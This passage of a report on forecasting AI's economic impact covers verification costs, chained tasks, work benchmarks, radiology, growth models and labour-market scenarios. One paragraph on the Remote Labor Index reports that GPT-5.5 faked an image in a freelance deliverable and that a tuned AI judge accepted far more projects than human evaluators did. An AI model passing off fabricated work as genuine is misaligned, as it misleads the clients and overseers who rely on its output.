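This would explain why the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds. It also fits the $60 job, where the quick check accounts for $10 of the $17.54 total at 99% success. Cutting the AI's price by 90% would save only another $1.80.

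Catalini and colleagues worry most about tasks where AI is cheap but checking its work isn't, because companies may stop checking when other people bear the losses. Suppose the AI succeeds 95% of the time and the company pays only $100 of each $5,000 loss. A job then costs the company $15.20 with the quick check and $7 without it, so the company drops the check. The total cost per job, including other people's losses, rises from $39.70 to $252. A forecaster who assumes that companies wait until AI is safe could therefore predict automation later than it happens. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make companies bear these losses, and they expect a market for insuring AI's work.

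Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of competent checkers to shrink. Junior staff learn judgement by doing routine work, so a company that automates that work may later have fewer experts to check it. This is plausible, but the effect would take years to show up, and they also think AI could train people faster by providing realistic practice.

Their argument is weakest where software can check the work. A proof checker can confirm a long mathematical proof without anybody reading it, so human time needn't limit verification in every field. For work without such a checker, they warn that using one AI to verify another creates false confidence, because both may miss the same errors.

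An experiment with the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index supports this warning. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that researchers tuned to match human decisions about earlier models. When they tried it on newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. People had therefore rejected at least 65% of the projects it accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, which was obvious only to someone who opened the 3D model.

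Yet the same researchers got better work from AI agents when an AI critic sent it back for revision. The judge also ranked the models in nearly the right order. An AI reviewer can therefore raise the success rate, *p*, and still be too lenient to replace the person who decides whether to accept the result. A modeller should treat requesting revisions and accepting results as separate uses, with separate error rates.

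### One hundred steps at 99%

Longer jobs give errors more chances to occur. If a job has 100 steps, each succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins it, the whole job succeeds only 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2026) applies this arithmetic to a production line with 50 stations. At 99% reliability per station, 60.5% of cycles run without a failure. At 99.9% the figure is 95.1%, and at 99.99% it is 99.5%. Improvements too small to notice at one station can therefore determine whether the line can run unattended.

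The arithmetic no longer applies if the system can correct its errors. Suppose a check after each of the 100 steps catches nine errors in ten, and the AI repeats a step until it passes. Only about 0.1% of steps then end in an uncaught error, and the whole job succeeds about 90% of the time. Programmers rely on this when they run automated tests after each change to their code.

Correction works when errors can be detected before they do harm and another attempt could succeed. Trying again doesn't help if the AI has misunderstood the instructions and makes the same mistake every time. Correction also comes too late if an error has already sent a payment to the wrong account.

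The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. At the opposite extreme, the same 1% of jobs would fail at every step and the other 99% would finish. Real work lies between these extremes, so a forecaster can't calculate the success rate of a long job from the average success rate of its steps.

### Chains of automated steps

A company that uses AI for several steps in a row may need only one human check at the end. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build a model around this saving. If each attempt takes *t* minutes of a worker's time to request and check, and the steps succeed with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, the expected time for the whole chain is

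*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

The worker repeats the entire chain until the result is right. A longer chain fails more often, but it takes no longer to check.

This can overturn the usual rule that each step should go to whoever is better at it. Suppose an analyst has to fetch data, analyse it and draft a report. AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and managing an attempt takes the analyst 10 minutes. Using AI for a single step takes 10/0.9 = 11.1 minutes of the analyst's time on average, while doing the middle step by hand takes 8 minutes. The analyst still saves time by giving AI the middle step, because AI is also doing the steps before and after it. If the analyst does the middle step by hand and uses AI for the other two, the report takes 30.2 minutes. If AI does all three steps and the analyst checks only the draft, the report takes 10/0.9³ = 13.7 minutes.

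The same mechanism makes the gains from better AI non-linear. For example, a job might have ten steps that each take 6 minutes by hand, with each attempt at a chain again taking 10 minutes to manage.

| AI's success rate per step | Cheapest arrangement | Worker's time per job |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Everything by hand | 60 minutes |
| 80% | Everything by hand | 60 minutes |
| 85% | Two AI chains of five steps | 45 minutes |
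| 90% | One AI chain of ten steps | 29 minutes |
| 95% | One AI chain of ten steps | 17 minutes |
| 99% | One AI chain of ten steps | 11 minutes |

Raising the success rate from 70% to 80% saves no time, while raising it from 80% to 90% halves the time. Just above 80%, AI goes from doing none of the ten steps to doing all of them. An economist who looked at this workplace before the success rate passed 80% would see years of technical progress with no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the next improvement would have no effect either.

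The model probably overstates the benefit of long chains. It assumes that the worker catches every failure by checking the final output, and that checking takes the same time however many steps came before. But a worker reading a polished report might not notice that the AI fetched the wrong year's data. If checking takes longer or misses more errors in longer chains, companies will keep more people in the middle of those chains.

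To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined an official US list of the tasks in each occupation with ratings of what AI could do and records of what people used Claude for. They found that AI tends to do consecutive steps, and that a similar step is more likely to be done by AI in occupations where AI does the neighbouring steps. Both patterns fit the theory, but a language model supplied the order of the steps, so the evidence depends on how well that order matches the way people work.

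### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Two jobs with the same share of automatable work can offer very different savings from automation. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does background research, writes examples and drafts slides in one block of preparation, so AI can do these steps in sequence. A tutor does many of the same things in short bursts between a pupil's questions. In their data, AI does less of the work in occupations where the steps suited to AI are scattered, even after allowing for the number of such steps. Exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, is therefore an incomplete guide to automation.

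Their model also explains why companies bundle tasks into jobs. Each specialist needs fewer skills and so costs less per hour, but specialists lose time handing work over to one another. In one three-task example, three specialists cost 9 units if handovers take no time, compared with 30 for one person who does everything. Once handovers take time, three specialists cost 18.5 units, and the cheapest arrangement, at 18, gives the first two tasks to one person. AI can change which arrangement is cheapest, so employers may regroup tasks into different jobs instead of simply removing tasks from existing ones. Something similar may be happening among freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* finds that clients on the platform Upwork are combining tasks in new ways.

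The effect on workers' pay and employment depends on which tasks are left. *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* (Krass, 2026) summarises a theory by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. When computers took over the routine parts of accounting clerks' work, the remaining problems required specialist knowledge. Wages rose and the number of jobs fell, because fewer people could do the work. Inventory clerks were left with simpler tasks, such as counting and weighing stock, so their wages fell and employment rose. A forecaster who knows only that AI will take over half of a job's tasks can't even predict whether pay will rise or fall.

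Many jobs also include work away from a screen. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* says that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but that using a computer is only one task among many in most actual jobs.

### Tests on single tasks and whole projects

Two benchmarks are meant to measure how close AI is to doing paid work. One is OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Its 1,320 tasks involve producing documents, spreadsheets, presentations and similar work. According to Epoch AI, an expert ranks the AI's version against a human professional's without knowing which is which. The professionals had an average of 14 years' experience. In updated results from 2026, the best model won or tied about 74% of these comparisons.

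The Remote Labor Index instead uses whole freelance projects, with a median price of $200, and its evaluators know which version a human made. According to the Dutch news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026), the best agent's share of acceptable projects rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 by 10 November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

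The best score has doubled about every three months, but two more doublings would take it past 100%. Part of the recent speed may come from the all-or-nothing pass mark. A project must meet every requirement to pass, so small gains on each one compound, as they do over the steps of a long job. Scores could therefore keep rising quickly even if the separate skills improved at a steady rate.

Some of the difference between 74% and 41% comes from the kind of work rather than its length. The Remote Labor Index includes 3D models, video and architectural plans, which are harder for AI than most office documents. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates within the index were flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken people longer, so a time horizon would describe them badly. For example, current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can make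 some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

Both tests also leave out much of what makes a job hard to hand over. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the tests to correlate with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do all the work of a profession. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client, which is often how a freelancer finds out what the client wants.

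Whether AI is competitive on a task depends on its cost as well as its success rate. In the July tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed most models to spend up to $50 per project and Claude Fable 5 up to $150. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, and a client can check the AI's work for $20, catches every error and pays the freelancer to redo the failures. If the AI costs $50, the client saves money once it succeeds more than 35% of the time. If it costs $150, the threshold is 85%. A 41% success rate would be enough at $50 but far too low at $150. Both figures were spending caps, so the average cost may have been lower.

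Clients can also choose which projects to give to AI. Welingelichte Kringen reports that AI does best on sound effects, logos, reports and finding data, and worst on projects with many files that must be consistent with each other, such as a 3D model of a house. AI may be well past the threshold for a studio that buys only sound effects and still far short of the threshold for an architect. Gans attributes this advantage to users who know where AI's gaps are.

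### Why radiologists still have jobs

Radiology seemed an obvious candidate for early automation because its images are digital and hospitals have millions of past examples for training. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The next year, researchers at Stanford University released CheXNet, a model that beat the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. By 2025 the US regulator had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology.

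Employment nevertheless grew. US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his forecast.

One reason is that most of these products look for only one condition or a few. A radiologist who gets a reliable answer about pneumonia still has to examine the same X-ray for tumours, fractures and everything else, so the AI may be excellent at its part and still save almost no time. Accuracy also tends to drop when a hospital's scanners or patients differ from those in the training data, so a hospital can't rely on the published figure without running its own tests.

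A missed cancer is like the $5,000 error, but much worse. Regulators have cleared most products as aids to a doctor, who remains responsible for the diagnosis and so still has to look at the scan. This makes the cost of checking, in the earlier formula, nearly as high as the cost of doing the job.

Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A study of three hospitals in Vancouver found that radiologists spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI took over all the interpretation and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle 1/0.64 = 1.56 times as many patients. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if the number of patients grew by less than 56%. Cheaper, faster scans encourage doctors to order more of them.

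AI is good enough to take over some parts of radiology. In 2022 a product called ChestLink received European certification to report on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist. It reports only on scans it can classify with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists, so it doesn't need to be able to read every X-ray. In Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, a large trial called MASAI used AI to identify low-risk scans that needed only one reader. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found at least as many cancers.

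Radiology is good evidence that a narrow system can beat specialists for years without replacing them. It is weaker evidence about general models, which might read the whole scan, compare it with the patient's history and write the report. Such a model would solve the problem of products that each detect only one condition, but hospitals would still need to know how often it misses something serious, and they would need legal permission to act on its report without a doctor reading the scan again.

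## From automated tasks to economic growth

A finance ministry needs to know the combined economic effect of thousands of changes like AI taking over part of radiology. Most economists who try to estimate this use a task-based model, which treats output as the result of many tasks and assigns each task to whichever person or machine does it more cheaply.

### Dividing tasks between people and machines

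Economists call machines, buildings and software "capital", and AI counts as capital too. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and checks ten invoices in that time, so each check costs $3. If software costs $2 an invoice, the company will use the software, and it will go back to the clerk only if the wage falls below $20. In general, capital takes a task when

*r* / *k* < *w* / *l*.

Here *r* is the cost of renting a unit of capital, *k* is how much of the task that unit does, *w* is the wage, and *l* is how much of the task a worker does.

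Every task has its own *k* and *l*, so the model does not have to assume that AI is general. AI does the tasks where it is the cheapest option, people do others, and older machines keep doing theirs. A modeller can make AI's capabilities very uneven across tasks and change them from year to year.

Economists often express the result as a change in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. They estimate TFP growth by subtracting the contributions of extra labour and capital from the growth of output. Suppose output and capital each grow by 3% and labour grows by 1%. If capital earns 40% of income and labour earns 60%, TFP growth is 3 − 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.2%.

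### One formula, five forecasts

If a company spends 10% of its budget on transcription and transcription becomes 30% cheaper, its total costs fall by 3%, so it can produce about 3% more with the same resources. Hulten's theorem, published in 1978, extends this reasoning to a whole economy. For AI, it gives

TFP gain ≈ share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour share.

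The calculation includes the labour share because AI saves labour costs, which are only part of total costs. The share of tasks worth automating depends on the automation threshold.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs of several forecasts that use versions of this formula. Daron Acemoglu (2024) calculated 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.66% over ten years. (Erdil's reconstruction gave 0.8% because it used rounder numbers.) Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) calculated 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 6.8%. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, gives three scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities.

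| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share worth automating, or in use | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (log) | 0.45 (log) | 0.80 (log) |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
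| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

The rows measure slightly different things. Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, uses the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate. Korinek and colleagues use the share of task instances that people or companies actually do with AI, which excludes tasks that would be profitable to automate but that nobody has automated yet. They also measure cost savings in logarithms, so their values of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 correspond to reductions of 26%, 36% and 55%. Their labour share covers the whole economy, whereas the other two forecasts adjust it for the kinds of work exposed to AI. Their TFP gains come from the full model, which gives slightly different results from the formula.

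After these conversions, the modest scenario looks much like Acemoglu's forecast. AI does 4% of tasks instead of 4.6% and saves 26% instead of 27%, but it does so in six years rather than ten.

Aghion and Bunel's result is about ten times Acemoglu's. Their exposed share is 3 times as large, their share worth automating 2.2 times, their cost saving 1.5 times and their labour share 1.07 times. On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for 47% of the gap, the share worth automating for 33%, the cost saving for 17% and the labour share for 3%. The formula's results for the modest and extreme scenarios differ 20-fold, with exposure, use and cost saving contributing almost equally. The forecasters therefore disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, which are the inputs that a progress model and a diffusion model should supply.

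### Weak links

The formula works well for modest savings. It becomes unreliable when some tasks get extremely cheap, because it holds each task's share of spending fixed. A better calculation needs a production function, which shows how the tasks combine into output. A common choice is

*Y* = [average of *Y*ᵢ^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)),

where *Y* is total output and *Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i*. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If *σ* is below one, every task is essential. When a task gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but not enough more to keep its share of spending from falling. Tasks that hold back total output in this way are weak links.

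With *σ* = 0.5 and tasks in two equal groups, the function becomes

1/*Y* = ½ × 1/*Y*₁ + ½ × 1/*Y*₂.

Suppose labour is the only input and *Y*, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ all start at 1. If AI makes the first half of the tasks free, *Y*₁ becomes infinite and its term disappears, leaving *Y* = 2*Y*₂. Output doubles if the people who did those tasks stop working. If they all move to the other half, *Y*₂ doubles and output quadruples.

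| AI makes half of all tasks | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move freely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as productive | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| 10 times as productive | 1.82 | 2.31 |
| 100 times as productive | 1.98 | 3.31 |
| Free | 2.00 | 4.00 |

If workers do not move to other work, a tenfold improvement on the automated tasks delivers most of the possible gain, and further progress adds very little. Most of the remaining benefit comes from what displaced workers do next, so a model of growth must also include the labour market.

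The choice of *σ* matters just as much. At 0.3, making the tasks free raises output by only 35% if workers stay put and by 169% if they move. At 1 or above, output would become infinite if any group of tasks were free.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. They point out that studies of how easily capital replaces labour usually find an elasticity below one, often between 0.3 and 0.7, and that the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. They also cite the share of US business income that goes to computing equipment, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously, as we would expect if weak links limit growth. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but acknowledge that some occupation-based estimates are above one.

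Jones and Tonetti illustrate the effect with software, which makes up about 2% of US output. With *σ* at 0.5, infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by only about 2%. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work with infinite productivity. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP, so with *σ* at 0.3, GDP would rise by just under a fifth.

The second result seems small partly because it leaves everyone else's work unchanged. In the example, cognitive work is half of all labour. If the displaced half of the workforce moved into the remaining jobs and was equally productive there, the same function would give a gain of about 48%. Investment in new machines would raise the gain further.

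### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much US growth since 1950 came from moving tasks from people to machines. No official statistics record this shift, so they had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

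In their model, automating a task produces growth only after the switch, as machines keep improving faster than people. A company switches when the machine becomes just as cheap as the worker, so it saves nothing at that moment. In private business, capital's productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than labour's. Capital earned about 35% of income, so this added 0.35 × 3.6 = 1.3 points a year to TFP growth. Everything else subtracted about 0.1 points, which leaves the 1.2% a year that the US achieved.

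They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero, rather than 42%, and further improvements to those machines would have added almost nothing.

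The 87% depends heavily on the AI tool's estimates. If automation happened at half the rate that Deep Research reported, machines' lead over people in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for lost growth in that case. The loss also varies with the elasticity, from 57% at 0.1 to 134% at 0.5. A 134% loss would mean that productivity fell. When the two economists presented the work in February 2026, they put automation's contribution at "around half", according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). The March version warns that its numbers may still change. Automation was probably a large part of past growth, but forecasts shouldn't rely much on the exact percentage.

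### Two simulations of future growth

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Higher output funds more research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks.

The simulation uses two rates at which machines gain on people. If machines keep gaining 3.6 points a year, economic growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. If machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, gaining 9.5 points a year, growth is about 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must still do some essential tasks. No real economy could have infinite income, so this result mainly shows when the model stops being usable.

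The fast simulation begins with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so it is not a forecast from today's economy. Jones and Tonetti treat the two cases as extremes and expect an outcome between them.

The simulations also vary whether machines can ever do the last 3% of tasks. If automation continues at its historical speed, this makes no visible difference to growth for 75 years, so a forecaster can leave open whether AI will become fully general. In the fast simulation, it determines whether growth explodes within about 35 years.

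The fast case has probably changed since March. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, July 2026) describes a fastest scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will come earlier than this scenario assumes.

### Objections to a slow acceleration

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the model as an account of past growth but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to transform the economy soon. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. Coey objects that companies have strong incentives to aim innovation at their bottlenecks, which should therefore disappear sooner.

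This is a fair criticism of the equations, but it is weaker against the forecast. Companies had the same incentive after 1950, so the historical rates that Jones and Tonetti use already include its effects. The objection holds if AI makes research easier to direct, or if AI developers can move faster from one bottleneck to the next.

Coey also suggests treating AI as digital labour that companies could accumulate by investing in it, so the slow growth of the human workforce would matter less. In the existing model, however, digital workers would already count as capital, which can fully replace people at any task where it is cheap enough. A separate category would be most useful for representing a single investment that improves thousands of tasks at once, as a new general AI model can. Even with this category, digital workers could not make up for a shortage of electricians.

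The objection that past parameters may not hold is harder to answer. The research equation uses fixed numbers for how much extra effort helps and how much existing knowledge makes new ideas easier or harder to find. AI could change both by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. The fast simulation only partly answers this objection, because it makes machines improve faster but leaves these two numbers unchanged. It also has no separate stock of AI ideas, so it can't represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular.

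The model also assigns each task entirely to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper, but Coey notes that people and AI often work on a task together. If better AI makes people more productive at the tasks they keep, the weak links get stronger. Korinek and colleagues include this joint use. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring some risks forward, even if growth is slow. Faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, but an attacker using AI that is superhuman at software engineering needs to damage only one, such as the financial system.

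### When AI agents can work together

These growth models deal with tasks one at a time, but companies also have to coordinate the people or machines that do them. *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), treats coordination as an ability separate from competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding or writing. Coordination determines how well productivity holds up as an organisation grows.

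In one example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, so the weaker skill holds it back. A firm of coders has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 3 on both skills is more competent than any of these people individually, but a firm of its copies still has a competence of 3, because identical copies can't make up for one another's weaknesses. If the AI firm coordinates as well as the mixed human firm, it produces three-fifths as much per member.

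Output per member in a firm of *m* members is

*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1+*m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c*−1),

where *L* is competence and *c* is coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the net effect of having more colleagues. It is a loss whenever *c* is below 1, so the best size for a firm is

*m* = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1.

The coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, which gives a best firm size of 6. The best size rises to 16.5 at a score of 0.9 and to 174 at 0.99. At a score of 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per member than a smaller one.

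AI is "supercompetent" once it exceeds every person at every task, and "supercooperative" once its coordination score passes 1. Supercooperative AI does not need to beat the best person at everything, so in this model partially capable systems could transform the economy if enough copies worked well together. Greater competence alone may make firms smaller, since managers can do more with AI agents. Once the coordination score passes 1, the market can switch suddenly to very large AI firms. Jobs disappear gradually if AI replaces people inside mixed firms, and abruptly if AI firms drive human firms out of business.

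Imas and colleagues think today's AI is well below the coordination threshold. They cite tests from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed at 41–87% of tasks, and others in which adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39–70%. More recently, OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of agents on open problems in mathematics still found it hard to get them to divide the work. But copies of one model can share their complete working state, which people cannot do, so the human limit on firm size may not apply to them for long.

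The paper offers this to explain why AI has become so capable with so little visible effect on the economy. The explanation is plausible, but slow diffusion and weak links would produce the same pattern. The paper describes its formula as somewhat ad hoc, and nobody has yet measured *c* for a real company or a team of agents. Until somebody does, forecasters can use the threshold to decide what to monitor but can't predict when it will be reached. Imas expects the effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment or market structure.

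### From a capability path to wages and unemployment

Korinek and colleagues built the most complete model linking AI's abilities to the labour market. It divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, which employ 62.4% of US workers, and all others, then tracks both groups month by month to 2030.

The modeller first sets the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of instances of those tasks for which people or companies use AI, and the saving on each. In mid-2026, AI could affect 14% of tasks and was used for 10% of their instances, so it did 1.4% of all the work people had previously done. The scenarios start from these values and then diverge.

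In the three scenarios, the capability input is an assumption guided by ratings of which tasks AI could do, not a benchmark result. The paper also shows how to derive it from people's expectations. In a survey of 10,980 US adults, the median respondent expected AI to match professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030. If all eight amount to 95% of cognitive work, six amount to 0.75 × 0.95 × 62.4% = 44% of all tasks. This conversion is crude, but a forecaster with a detailed capability profile could use a better one.

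In the substantial scenario, AI does 30% × 40% = 12% of the work by 2030. It does three-quarters of that alone and helps people with the rest, so 9% of the work moves from people to capital. One new human task appears for every four that AI takes over, which reduces people's net loss to about 6.8% of the work.

AI then affects wages in two opposite ways. Cheaper work makes the economy more productive. If companies could get any amount of capital at an unchanged price, all of that gain would go to wages, which would rise by about 5.5%. But automation also increases the demand for capital. When the supply of capital grows slowly, its owners can charge more for it, and average wages rise by only about 2%.

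Displaced office workers have to look for other kinds of work. Cheaper cognitive work raises demand for that work, because the tasks in production limit one another. For example, companies that produce building designs faster may need more builders. But pay in cognitive jobs closes only half of the gap to its new level each year, so employers lay people off in the meantime. Changing occupations also takes time, since an accountant can't become an electrician at once. In the substantial scenario, an unemployed office worker's search for other kinds of work is only 8% as effective as that of someone with experience in that work.

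| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
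| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

GDP rises by much more than TFP because companies also invest more. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI, and GDP is about a third larger. Labour's share of income is about a quarter smaller, so total labour income is almost unchanged and nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

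Growth can be fast even with weak links, since the extreme scenario includes them and still reaches 15.4%. Jones co-wrote both papers, so the difference from the slower simulations comes mainly from the inputs. In the extreme scenario, 27% of human work shifts to AI working alone between 2024 and 2030, or roughly 5% of the remaining work each year. The rate for private business was 1.7% in the historical data that Jones and Tonetti use.

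The wage and unemployment figures are also sensitive to assumptions unrelated to AI's abilities, so two economists who agree about AI could disagree about whether wages will rise or fall. If capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, the average wage in the extreme scenario falls by 9.2% instead of rising by 9.7%. If capital is available without limit at the old price, the average wage rises by 30.1%. When pay in cognitive jobs adjusts immediately, it falls by 42% and unemployment among cognitive workers is 2.6%. When it adjusts very slowly, pay rises slightly and unemployment reaches 24%.

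### What the scenarios leave out

The model's largest omission is robotics. It includes AI's effects on cognitive tasks only, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. The 33.6% pay rise outside cognitive occupations depends on this omission, because those workers gain from a richer economy without competing against machines. Capable robots would remove some weak links and raise GDP further, but they would also take some of the jobs that displaced office workers need. Leaving robots out may be reasonable for most physical jobs until 2030, but the recent jump in robot scores makes it riskier after that.

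The effect of further progress in cognitive AI also depends on physical work. *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work*, a paper on the Brookings website, finds that when intellectual and physical work complement each other, the effect of additional AI on wages levels off as AI grows. A forecaster who projects only cognitive abilities may therefore miss what changes wages after that point.

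The model also leaves out the possibility that job losses reduce spending and so cause further job losses. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) builds a task-based model of this effect. Suppose a company with a tenth of a market replaces some of its staff, who then spend less on its industry's products. The company keeps all of the savings in wages but bears only about a tenth of the resulting fall in sales, and its rivals bear the rest. Companies may therefore automate more than is good for them collectively, even if they all foresee the result. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on automation to correct this. The effect depends on workers being slow to find new jobs, so omitting it would matter most in something like the extreme scenario.

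Workers within each group are identical and earn the same wage, so the model can't show what happens to a 55-year-old translator who has to start again in another occupation. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists other criticisms from economists who read an early draft. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink, and some thought the extreme scenario was really a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, since in the model AI increases research spending only by raising GDP.

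## AI research that is only partly automated

AI's effect on the pace of research matters most in AI research, because faster research produces better AI, which can speed up the research again. This loop can begin well before AI is general, since AI only has to help with part of the work. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it.

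### How much a partial speed-up is worth

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay as they are, so the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, the speed-up is

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 5.

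A laboratory can do better than this if it moves resources to the work that AI hasn't sped up. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory with a fixed budget that does exactly that. If AI raises output per dollar *s*-fold on tasks that take up a share *f* of the budget, progress speeds up by a factor of

[1 − *f*(1 − *s*^(−*b*))]^(−1/*b*).

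The number *b* measures the strength of the bottlenecks. At *b* = 1, the laboratory needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and the formula gives the same answer as the 100-day project. Jones cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which imply that *b* is about ½ in a typical field.

| Share of research that AI speeds up | 10 times faster, *b* = 1 | 10 times faster, *b* = ½ | Infinitely fast, *b* = 1 | Infinitely fast, *b* = ½ |
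|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5 | 25 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 8.1 | 20 | 400 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | No limit | No limit |

The bottlenecks make only a modest difference when AI is ten times faster, but an enormous difference when it is much better. Some ceiling remains until AI can do everything.

Jones also works out what a tenfold speedup in progress would require, starting from a field where people do half the tasks and machines account for a third of spending. With *b* at ½, AI has to automate about half of the human tasks before such a speedup is possible, however intelligent it is. If it automates 60% of them, machines have to become 100 times as productive, and at 80% only 10 times. The range of research tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does a few of them. As evidence for strong bottlenecks, Jones points out that his computer can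 run a regression in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match.

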